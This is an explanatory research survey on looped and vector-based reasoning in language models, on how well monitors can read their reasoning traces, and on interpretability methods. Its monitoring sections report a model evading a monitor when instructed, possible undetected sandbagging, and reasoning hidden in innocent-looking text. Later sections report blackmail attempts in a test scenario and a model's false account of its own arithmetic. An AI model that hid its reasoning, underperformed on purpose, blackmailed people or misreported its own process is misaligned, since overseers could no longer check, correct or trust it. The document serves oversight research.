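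Astral Codex Ten sets out the case for not worrying much about a small amount of looping, in which a model runs the same layers several times before writing the next token. On this argument, safety depends on how many layers of computation a model can run before it has to write something down. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of work, a 100-layer model has to put parts of it into its trace, where a monitor may catch them. A model with 1,000 ordinary layers wouldn't have to, and neither would one that ran 100 layers ten times. Nobody objected when GPT-3 had 96 layers to GPT-2's 48, so a similar increase through looping shouldn't cause alarm.

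This is a good argument about any given depth, and it matches how researchers calculate serial depth, but it is less informative about how quickly depth could grow. Adding real layers means training and storing a larger network, whereas changing a setting in a model like Huginn can raise its depth from 132 to 260. Each extra round still takes more computation, but a company with a looped model would find it much easier to try 20 rounds than to build a network ten times as deep.

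Outsiders also can't check the "within a factor of two" figure, because it compares an undisclosed number with the number of layers in GPT-4, which OpenAI never published.

Most of the remaining criticism is about what other companies will do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the group behind *AI 2027*, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but warned that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to help set an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he considered the risk of a gradual move towards many loops very serious.

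### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and often leaving out the evidence a monitor would need. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but didn't disappear everywhere. In one test, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in the trace seemed unrelated to that opinion.

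A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor that saw everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse.

When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the style of their traces, such as alternating between capital and lowercase letters, Astra followed them in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model deliberately underperforming.

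OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. When a secret maths task was hard enough to require written steps, a monitor always noticed them. This is reassuring for tasks with incriminating steps, but less so for tasks where the written part would look innocent, such as working out a timetable.

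The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra's raw traces are generally understandable, but more of their phrases are unclear. The institute expected some of these to make sense with more context. It also had early evidence that the traces become harder to read in later turns of a long task.

Nothing published so far shows that looping caused any of this. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its trace, but that statement doesn't cover the rest of the decline. In his essay, Pachocki attributes the broader trend to three changes, none of them architectural. Models need a trace less often, they have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other models. OpenAI has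 to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

Raschka adds that more capable models often write less because they make fewer mistakes. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to perform equally well, and nobody takes this as a sign that Sol's reasoning is being hidden. Fewer mistakes could explain much of the shortening, but the shortening still isn't harmless, because a monitor that needs a missing sentence will fail regardless of why it is missing.

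Looping could still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI found that control over the trace rises together with the ability to answer without one, and extra depth should improve that ability. The institute estimates Astra's time horizon on maths without a trace at about 30 minutes, while Sol's is 3.6 minutes. Doubling the depth could account for a gap this large because depth can have a disproportionate effect. In the example with the boxes, each extra layer doubled the length of the chain a model could follow.

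The pattern of Astra's improvements suggests that depth was not the main cause. More depth should help most with puzzles where each deduction depends on the one before. Yet in the tests without a trace described earlier, Astra did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on Sudoku, while its competition maths score was nearly double GPT-5.5's. Better pretraining would explain this pattern more easily. To measure the effect of looping properly, OpenAI would have to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with loops and one without, and compare their traces. It hasn't published such a comparison.

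The full-bandwidth transformer gives only a hint that reasoning in vectors might shorten a model's traces. A version with a billion parameters wrote shorter traces on maths problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after its developers trained it to follow instructions. They also didn't check whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the traces as much.

### What holds back reasoning entirely in vectors

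One reason developers haven't dropped the written trace is that training with feedback is slow. When an ordinary transformer learns from a text of 1,000 tokens, it processes all the positions at the same time, because the text already supplies every input. With feedback, the input at each position is the output of the position before it, so the model has to make 1,000 passes one after another, and most of the hardware that makes large-scale training possible would sit idle. Looping avoids this problem because all the positions can still go through each round together, which is probably one reason looped models have grown larger than feedback models.

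This obstacle is weaker later in training. A developer can pretrain a model on text in the usual way and add vector feedback afterwards, as Hao and colleagues did. In reinforcement learning, the model already has to write its attempts one token at a time, so generating vectors instead wouldn't take much longer. Learning from the attempts would take longer, because every change to the weights also changes all the vectors that follow. Researchers are finding faster approximations. *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (Wu, Teng and Tu, 2025) starts with guesses for all the vectors and improves them together over a few rounds. This cut training and running time by nearly half with no loss of accuracy, though the tests used small models and short problems.

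The other obstacle is the lack of examples. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, and Astral Codex Ten argues that models learn to use a trace largely from reading it. No similar collection exists of good reasoning in vector form. Coconut shows how much this matters, since it did no better than a model that answered immediately unless its training gradually replaced written steps with vectors.

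It also shows a way round the problem, which is to start training from written solutions. Current models can produce as many of these as a developer wants. Once a model can do something useful with its vectors, rewards for correct answers could improve them without further examples. A model trained this way might at first use vectors for familiar steps, as CODI seems to, and later drift away from those steps because its reasoning isn't restricted to a vocabulary.

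Looping is also limited by the computation it requires. Each extra round adds computation for every token, so a model with a fixed compute budget can process fewer tokens. Nanbeige's developers settled on two rounds for this reason, and Astra's limited depth suggests that OpenAI may have made a similar calculation. The best number of rounds could rise if computation becomes cheaper or training more stable. None of these obstacles has been proved insurmountable, and all the published attempts to overcome them used models far smaller than Astra.

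## What do non-human procedures look like when researchers find them?

A model that reasons in vectors may still use methods that a schoolchild would recognise. People do a lot of their thinking without words, so a lack of words doesn't make a procedure non-human. The method matters more, and in a few cases researchers have worked out a network's method in enough detail to compare it with ours.

### People also reason without words

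Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do arithmetic, make plans, work out causes and judge what someone else believes. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review such cases together with brain scans of healthy people. The scans show a network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that responds to sentences whether people hear, read or produce them, but responds little when they do sums, follow a formal argument or read computer code. Deaf children who grow up for years with almost no access to language still learn mathematics and causal reasoning, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

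Two people with severe aphasia could still reason logically in a study by Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. The two, S.A. and G.S., struggled to tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". But when they had to infer the rule that changed one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as people without brain damage do. Both also scored well above average for their age on a test of visual patterns. In brain scans of healthy adults, harder deductions produced no extra activity in the language network, and inferring a rule produced less than a quarter as much activity there as reading sentences did.

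Other patients did much worse. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports on people with Wernicke's aphasia, who have trouble with the meanings of words. None of them sorted more than one category in a card-sorting problem, while 70% of all the patients in the study sorted at least two. The study supports the claim that reasoning doesn't depend on grammar, but not the claim that it is independent of word meanings. Kean and colleagues' general answer to findings like this is that strokes often damage reasoning areas next to the language areas.

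That may well be true, but S.A.'s case doesn't prove it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, which seems to describe the same patient, found that S.A. could still match words to pictures. Brain scan results are also mixed. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a reasoning task activated language areas in native users of sign language. There is strong evidence that people can reason without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can reason without word meanings.

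Kean and colleagues add that people use words, digits and diagrams to store partial results outside their heads, much as a transformer uses its trace.

### How to tell whether a procedure is new

Suppose someone asks what time it will be nine hours after five o'clock. The function is the link between question and answer, in this case addition that starts again after 12, so 5 plus 9 gives 2. The algorithm is the series of steps that produces the answer, such as counting forward nine hours, or adding 5 and 9 to get 14 and then subtracting 12. The physical realisation is whatever carries out the steps, such as fingers, brain cells or a computer chip. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction in the 1980s.

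A procedure is new if its intermediate quantities, or the way it combines them, differ from those of any method people use. A calculator that adds to get 14 and then subtracts 12 is not using a new procedure, because it runs a person's algorithm on different hardware. A model that gives an answer no person would give isn't necessarily using one either, since it may have made a mistake in a familiar method.

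The program that computed Catalan numbers by two different rules showed that correct answers can't establish this. Researchers have to find the intermediate quantities in the model's activations, change them, and check whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

"New" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody uses the method in their head, though any mathematician could explain it, or that nobody had thought of the method before. The second claim is much stronger, and the best-understood example in a transformer supports only the first.

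### Adding by turning a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it could do nearly all of the others as well.

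A 12-hour clock illustrates the method the model had learned. Each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 5 and 9 means adding 150 and 270 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The method doesn't need to check whether the total passed 12, because a full turn returns the hand to where it started.

The network has no dial, so it stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

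cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

With 150 and 270 degrees, this gives (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5, which is the cosine of both 60 and 300 degrees. A matching rule for the sine gives 0.87, and only 60 degrees fits both values.

The network chooses an answer by scoring every candidate c on how closely its angle matches the total. On the 12-hour clock, the score would be the cosine of the gap between the two angles, which is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock. This works badly on a clock with 113 hours because neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the one next to it 0.998.

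The network gets round this by using several dials that turn at different speeds:

score(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k · cos( w_k (a + b − c) ), with w_k = 2πk / 113

Here a and b are the numbers to add, k is the number of full turns a dial makes in 113 hours, and α_k is the weight of that dial. This network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines peak together only at the right answer. If all five dials had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the one next to it about −2.

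Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output, a technique called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, and removing all five left it performing no better than chance. When they kept those five and removed everything else, its loss, a measure of error, fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from the formula. The loss rose by only 3%, and the network got just as many sums right.

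This counts as a new procedure, but only in the weaker sense. The trigonometry is centuries old, yet people don't work out the time by multiplying sines, because they find it easier to count or carry. The network learned this method because it consists largely of multiplications and additions, which suit rotation well, and because training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a memorised table.

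The network built most of the rotation method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its performance on new sums stayed poor. Anyone who watched only its answers would have thought it had only memorised its examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who called the rotation method the "clock" and found that some networks use another, which they named "pizza". A single network can also run several algorithms side by side.

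### How language models add

A network trained only to add might find a neat trick that a language model, with thousands of other things to learn, would not. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They traced which features (patterns in the activations that researchers can label) influenced which others.

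The model adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features that work in parallel. One set estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other set computes only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

People do parts of this too. Most know that 6 and 9 make 15 without working it out, and many check a sum with a rough estimate. But a person adding on paper uses the last digits to find out what to carry, while Haiku uses the rough total in place of the carried 1.

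When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. It learned to explain them from people's descriptions of the school method, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the computation.

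Haiku gave this false account after doing the sum in a single forward pass, so the account was not a reasoning trace. If Haiku had written out the sum column by column, later passes could have read the carried 1 from the text, and the account might well have been true.

The model also uses the same features to add numbers in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 is active when the model is about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9, the model predicted 1998.

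### Rotation or rules of thumb?

Two other studies give seemingly conflicting accounts of how language models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds a version of the clock method in three models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. Height can represent the size of a number, and position around the helix can represent something that repeats, such as the last digit. In one model, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. At some layers, a helix with nine adjustable numbers described the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27.

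*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule and their effects add up. One neuron in its examples most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05", and the study classifies it by the pattern and range of results it responds to. In an invented example, one rule might promote totals between 90 and 100 and another totals ending in 5, so the model would answer 95, which satisfies both.

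These accounts may be closer than their titles suggest. In a model that used a helix, someone looking at one neuron at a time might see one that is active for totals ending in 5 and another that is active for totals in the nineties. Haiku's two sets of features closely resemble the two directions on a helix, with rough size as the height and the last digit as the position around it. The clock network's individual neurons also followed simple formulas, and its method became clear only when Nanda and colleagues put them together.

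An experiment could still distinguish between the two explanations. If a model adds by rotation, turning the angle by one step should raise the answer by one for almost any pair of numbers. If it uses separate rules, disabling one should affect only the sums it covers. The models themselves could also use different methods, since small networks can learn different algorithms for the same task.

None of these studies found a model adding in columns, but they agree that a model can get sums right while handling the size and last digit fairly separately. People may have a similar division. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, damage to language tends to affect exact number skills much more than rough estimates. The resemblance is loose, because both halves of Haiku's method run inside a language model.

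### Counting the letters in a line

It is harder to find a human counterpart for how Haiku writes text with a fixed line length. A person writing by hand can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, which don't show how wide the words would be on a page. Yet Haiku determines a document's line length from its first few lines and then breaks new lines in the right places.

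*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published in October 2025) explains how a language model decides when to start a new line. In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the line will come to 46 with the space, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to start a new line.

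Haiku places counts along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, so that neighbouring counts are close together but still distinguishable. This is a compromise between storing the count as a single growing number and giving each value its own direction in the activations. With a single number and 150 possible values, either the largest would have to be enormous or neighbouring values would be too close to tell apart. A separate direction for every value would waste space. The maximum line length has its own curve.

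An attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, compares the character count with the line length. It rotates one of their curves so that each count lines up with a slightly greater line length, which makes the match strongest when the line is almost full. A single head can't measure the remaining space. One head, for example, responds in much the same way to 5 characters left as to 17. Several heads with different rotations can measure it together.

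In the last step, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. It stores these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the account by changing the model's activations. Replacing the part that stored the count with the average for some other count changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part had a large effect only where a new line was due. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

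Whether this procedure is new depends on how closely one looks. In outline, the model counts the characters, subtracts the count from the line length and compares the result with the length of the next word, as a typesetter might. But the model subtracts by rotating one curve against another, which is unfamiliar. That could count as a different algorithm or as an unusual physical realisation of an ordinary one, and the three-level test doesn't define the boundary between the two.

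Brains may have something similar. Gurnee and colleagues point out that mice have place cells, which are active when the animal is in a particular spot, and boundary cells, which are active at a certain distance from a wall. Haiku has features that are active for a range of positions in a line and others that are active for a range of distances from its end. A brain could use something like rotating curves even though no one experiences their own thinking that way.

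### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that a program can find something nobody had thought of comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract AlphaZero's concepts that seemed to go beyond what people knew. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving such positions.

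This suggests that a machine can learn a concept that experts lack but can be taught. The concept helps a player recognise a type of position, but it doesn't describe the procedure AlphaZero used to choose its moves. The evidence of improvement also comes from only four people.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts out with an enormous amount of human writing, so it has far more reason to use human ideas. Yet even AlphaZero arrived at many human ideas by itself. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work that found that AlphaZero learned familiar chess concepts early in training and later reinvented much of human opening theory.

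### Many of the steps look familiar

Lindsey and colleagues also found Haiku reasoning in ways that people do, using the same tools that uncovered its way of adding. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answered "Austin", its activations contained features for Texas, so it seemed to have worked out the state and then looked up its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A more direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, much as a person might both work out an answer and half remember it.

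The model plans ahead when it writes verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second ending in "starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a word of their own at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their method misses some plans.

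Haiku also does some of its work in no particular language. It used much the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and separate features to choose the language of the answer. The studies of aphasia suggest that people are broadly similar, since they can often reason when they can't put the result into words.

In 2026, Brauer and colleagues traced DeepSeek V3's arithmetic across a row of filler dots and found equally familiar steps.

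This list probably makes models look more human than they are. Researchers can label only the features that mean something to a person, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Any strange procedures are more likely to be among the other three-quarters. The clock method was easier to recognise because the task was small and the mathematics was already in textbooks, and a method that isn't in textbooks would be much harder to spot.

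### Has reasoning training produced a new procedure?

None of these unusual methods came from the training that produces reasoning models. The clock network learned from sums with the answers supplied. Line breaks are common in pretraining text, and even very small models learn to predict them. Claude 3.5 Haiku found 95 in one forward pass, without a trace. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning from wins and losses, but only at board games. None of the examples involves an unreadable trace, so they can't show that "marinade" or "disclaim" marks a new way of thinking.

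These examples make it plausible that outcome-based training could produce a non-human procedure. The clock network and AlphaZero were both trained to meet a standard of success without being taught a method, and both learned something their developers hadn't built in. Training puts less pressure on reasoning models to develop new methods, because they have already learned many human ones and training can reward whichever of those works.

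A new procedure might also consist entirely of familiar parts. When Haiku completes (4 + 5) × 3, the features that add 4 and 5 push it towards outputting "9". Other features detect that the expression isn't finished, and the model uses the 9 to get 27. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine such parts in an order that no person would choose. A researcher who examined each part separately would find it familiar, because only the order would be new.

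A reasoning model's behaviour can look non-human without revealing its algorithm. Marjanović and Patel gave R1 sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. R1 wrote longer traces for these than for ordinary comparisons, and people find them harder too. But its traces for the ordinary sentences were most often about 1,000 tokens long, with a second group around 3,000, which is far more deliberation than any English speaker needs for a simple sentence. That is a good reason to doubt that R1 thinks as people do, but it doesn't show what R1 computes instead.

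To trace a procedure to reasoning training, researchers would need copies of a model from before and after that training. They would have to find a mechanism that exists only in the later copy, work out its steps, and show that removing it removes some of the improvement. To connect the mechanism to an unreadable trace, they could copy the activations at a word like "marinade" from one problem into another, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, and check whether the first problem's answer carried over. If it did, the model would be storing a result at that word, but researchers would still have to find out how the model had calculated it.

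## How can one check what a model is doing internally?

Researchers have several tools for finding out what a model's activations contain and how the model uses them. Their outputs range from a single number to a paragraph of English, and the most readable outputs tend to be the hardest to trust.

### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe looks for one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. The researcher collects activations from cases where the answer is clear and uses them to fit a weight for each number in the activation:

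p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Probes take little compute and can be very accurate. For example, the one in *Why2Speak* scored 0.976 out of 1.

A probe with a high score may have learned to detect the wrong thing, such as prompt length if most of the test prompts were longer than the other prompts. A probe can also recover information that the model has but doesn't use, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). And it can find only what someone thought to look for, so it is a poor way to discover a new procedure.

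The logit lens doesn't need a target. After the last layer, a transformer multiplies its activation by a fixed matrix, W_U, to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the activation from an earlier layer ℓ, as if the layers in between didn't exist:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(h_ℓ) )

The "norm" step rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a middle layer might put "spider" near the top, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

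This works only if the earlier layer represents "spider" in much the same way as the last layer does. That is roughly true in the later layers, but in earlier ones the lists are often meaningless. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Because it is trained to predict the model's final output, it tends to show the answer, "8", and miss the intermediate step, "spider".

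### Activation patching

To test what information a model uses to reach an answer, researchers have to change something inside the model. In activation patching, they ask the model how many legs a spider has and save the activation at one layer and position. They then ask the same question about an ant, paste in the saved activation, and see whether the answer changes from 6 to 8. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the information that affects the answer is.

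The map can be misleading. If the model had already computed "8" at that point, the patch will change the answer without showing that the model ever represented a spider. A patch can also put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own, so a wrong answer may only mean that the patch broke something. A patch that changes nothing doesn't prove that the position is unused, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere. When Brauer and colleagues patched rows of dots, the answer failed to carry over in 87% of pairs, but those dots may still have held useful information that one patch couldn't transfer.

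### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Patching shows where information is but gives it no name. For names, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of fixed directions, using only a few at a time. It minimises

‖ h − Σ_i a_i d_i ‖² + λ Σ_i |a_i|

where d_i is a direction, a_i is how strongly it is active, and λ sets the penalty for using many directions at once. Each direction is a feature. Someone, or another model, reads the texts in which it is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas".

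An attribution graph then estimates, for one prompt, how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's two-part method of addition this way and confirmed it by changing the features.

Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and a feature's label is a guess based on examples. The features also never rebuild the activation perfectly, so a graph can miss whatever they leave out. An unfamiliar procedure may show up only as separate features. Haiku's line counting, for instance, appears as many features, and researchers had to notice that together they form a curve.

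### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations* introduces a lens meant to work in earlier layers too. Its authors calculated how a tiny change in an activation at layer ℓ would alter the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. The resulting table of numbers, J_ℓ, is a Jacobian, so the method is called the J-lens. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ before applying the logit lens gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one prompt.

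Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction. An activation's J-space component is the closest match to the activation that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

To test whether the model uses this component, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in an activation and left the rest unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't just contain a hidden "8".

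The researchers also built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they kept the J-space values fixed.

Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to nearly zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exams and judgements of grammar. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, as one would expect if a trace replaces some of the model's internal memory. Anthropic claims in its public summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates the result because the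 model could still pass the multiple-choice exams.

### What lies outside it

At any layer, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Variance isn't the same as computation, and much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, but the model also uses some of it for more than that. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

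Line breaking gave a similar result. While the model was wrapping text at a fixed width, the J-lens showed no character counts, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model had to state the length of a line, the J-lens did show the counts, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Line counting is one of the least human-like procedures that researchers have worked out in a language model, and the J-lens failed to detect it while the model was using it. This suggests that the J-lens is poorly suited to finding non-human procedures. It seems best at finding the part of the computation that resembles thinking in words.

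### What critics say about the J-space

Anthropic published comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was convinced that models have some kind of internal working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. His team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The tests with several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker. In questions with an unstated step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so that test didn't show that Qwen was using the step.

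Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also questions Anthropic's result from a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, along with related ones, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 to 13 in 180. Nanda says that removing the directions may simply have stopped the model from writing such words, which would alter the reasoning that followed.

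In an amateur test on GPT-2 small, the ordinary logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens may therefore not work well on every model, though a model that small may do little silent reasoning for it to find. The J-lens may also miss long-range plans. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses its output mathematically as predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text.

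Other critics doubt the comparison with the brain. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Patrick Butlin and colleagues note that the paper doesn't show Claude has such separate systems. Whether Claude has them matters for debates about consciousness, but the swap results don't depend on it.

### Decoders that answer in English

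The J-lens names single tokens, so it can show "spider" and "legs" but not how the model relates them. Decoders instead return whole sentences. In 2024 Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this to arbitrary questions. An oracle is typically a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Researchers insert the original model's activations into the oracle's input, where words would normally go, and add a question such as "Does the model think this is a test?"

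Oracles can report information that the text never states, even from fine-tuned models whose activations they didn't see in training. But what they learn depends on the questions they are trained on. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a recipe by Choi and colleagues for an oracle that reads every layer of a Qwen model. Three-quarters of the recipe's training examples are about the user or the surrounding text, and only 5% are about the next step in a reasoning trace.

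Oracles also make errors that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work that found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check, and notes that they often answer even when their confidence is low. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks each question twice, swapping the order of "evaluation" and "deployment", because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can also create blind spots for particular concepts.

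One remedy for an oracle's errors is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. This removes random errors but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. One model, V, turns an activation into a description, and another, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

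E ‖ h − R(V(h)) ‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be true. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions were readable and informative, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they also contained false claims about the text the model had read, at a rate that didn't fall with training.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training a decoder to describe activations made its descriptions better for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Training on distributions of possible activations instead of single ones limited this increase.

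### Asking the model itself

Asking the model what it is thinking is simpler, but researchers then need a way to know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first released in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put a known concept into the model so that its answer could be checked. He computed a direction for a word from the activations that the word produced, added that direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model succeeds only if it detects the injection and names the concept. In control trials, which have no injection, a claim to have noticed one counts as a false positive.

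Claude models in production had essentially no false positives, while models that had only been pretrained had many and did no better than chance overall. Detection depends heavily on the concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model detected 242 of 500 concepts in at least 32% of trials each.

Models may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that a Qwen model and a Llama model often detected an injected concept but named the wrong one. Neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama), but with so few trials, the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

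A model's denial is weak evidence too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost always denied that a concept had been injected. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The logit lens showed internal signs of detection that faded in the last layers. With nine possible concepts, the model's reports carried 1.05 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

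These experiments show that models sometimes have real access to a concept in their activations, but not that they can describe their own procedures, which is what matters for odd reasoning. In Sonnet 4.5, injections outside the J-space produced few correct reports, so the model may be unable to report the processes that are hardest to see from outside. Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is consistent with this limitation.

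### The translation problem

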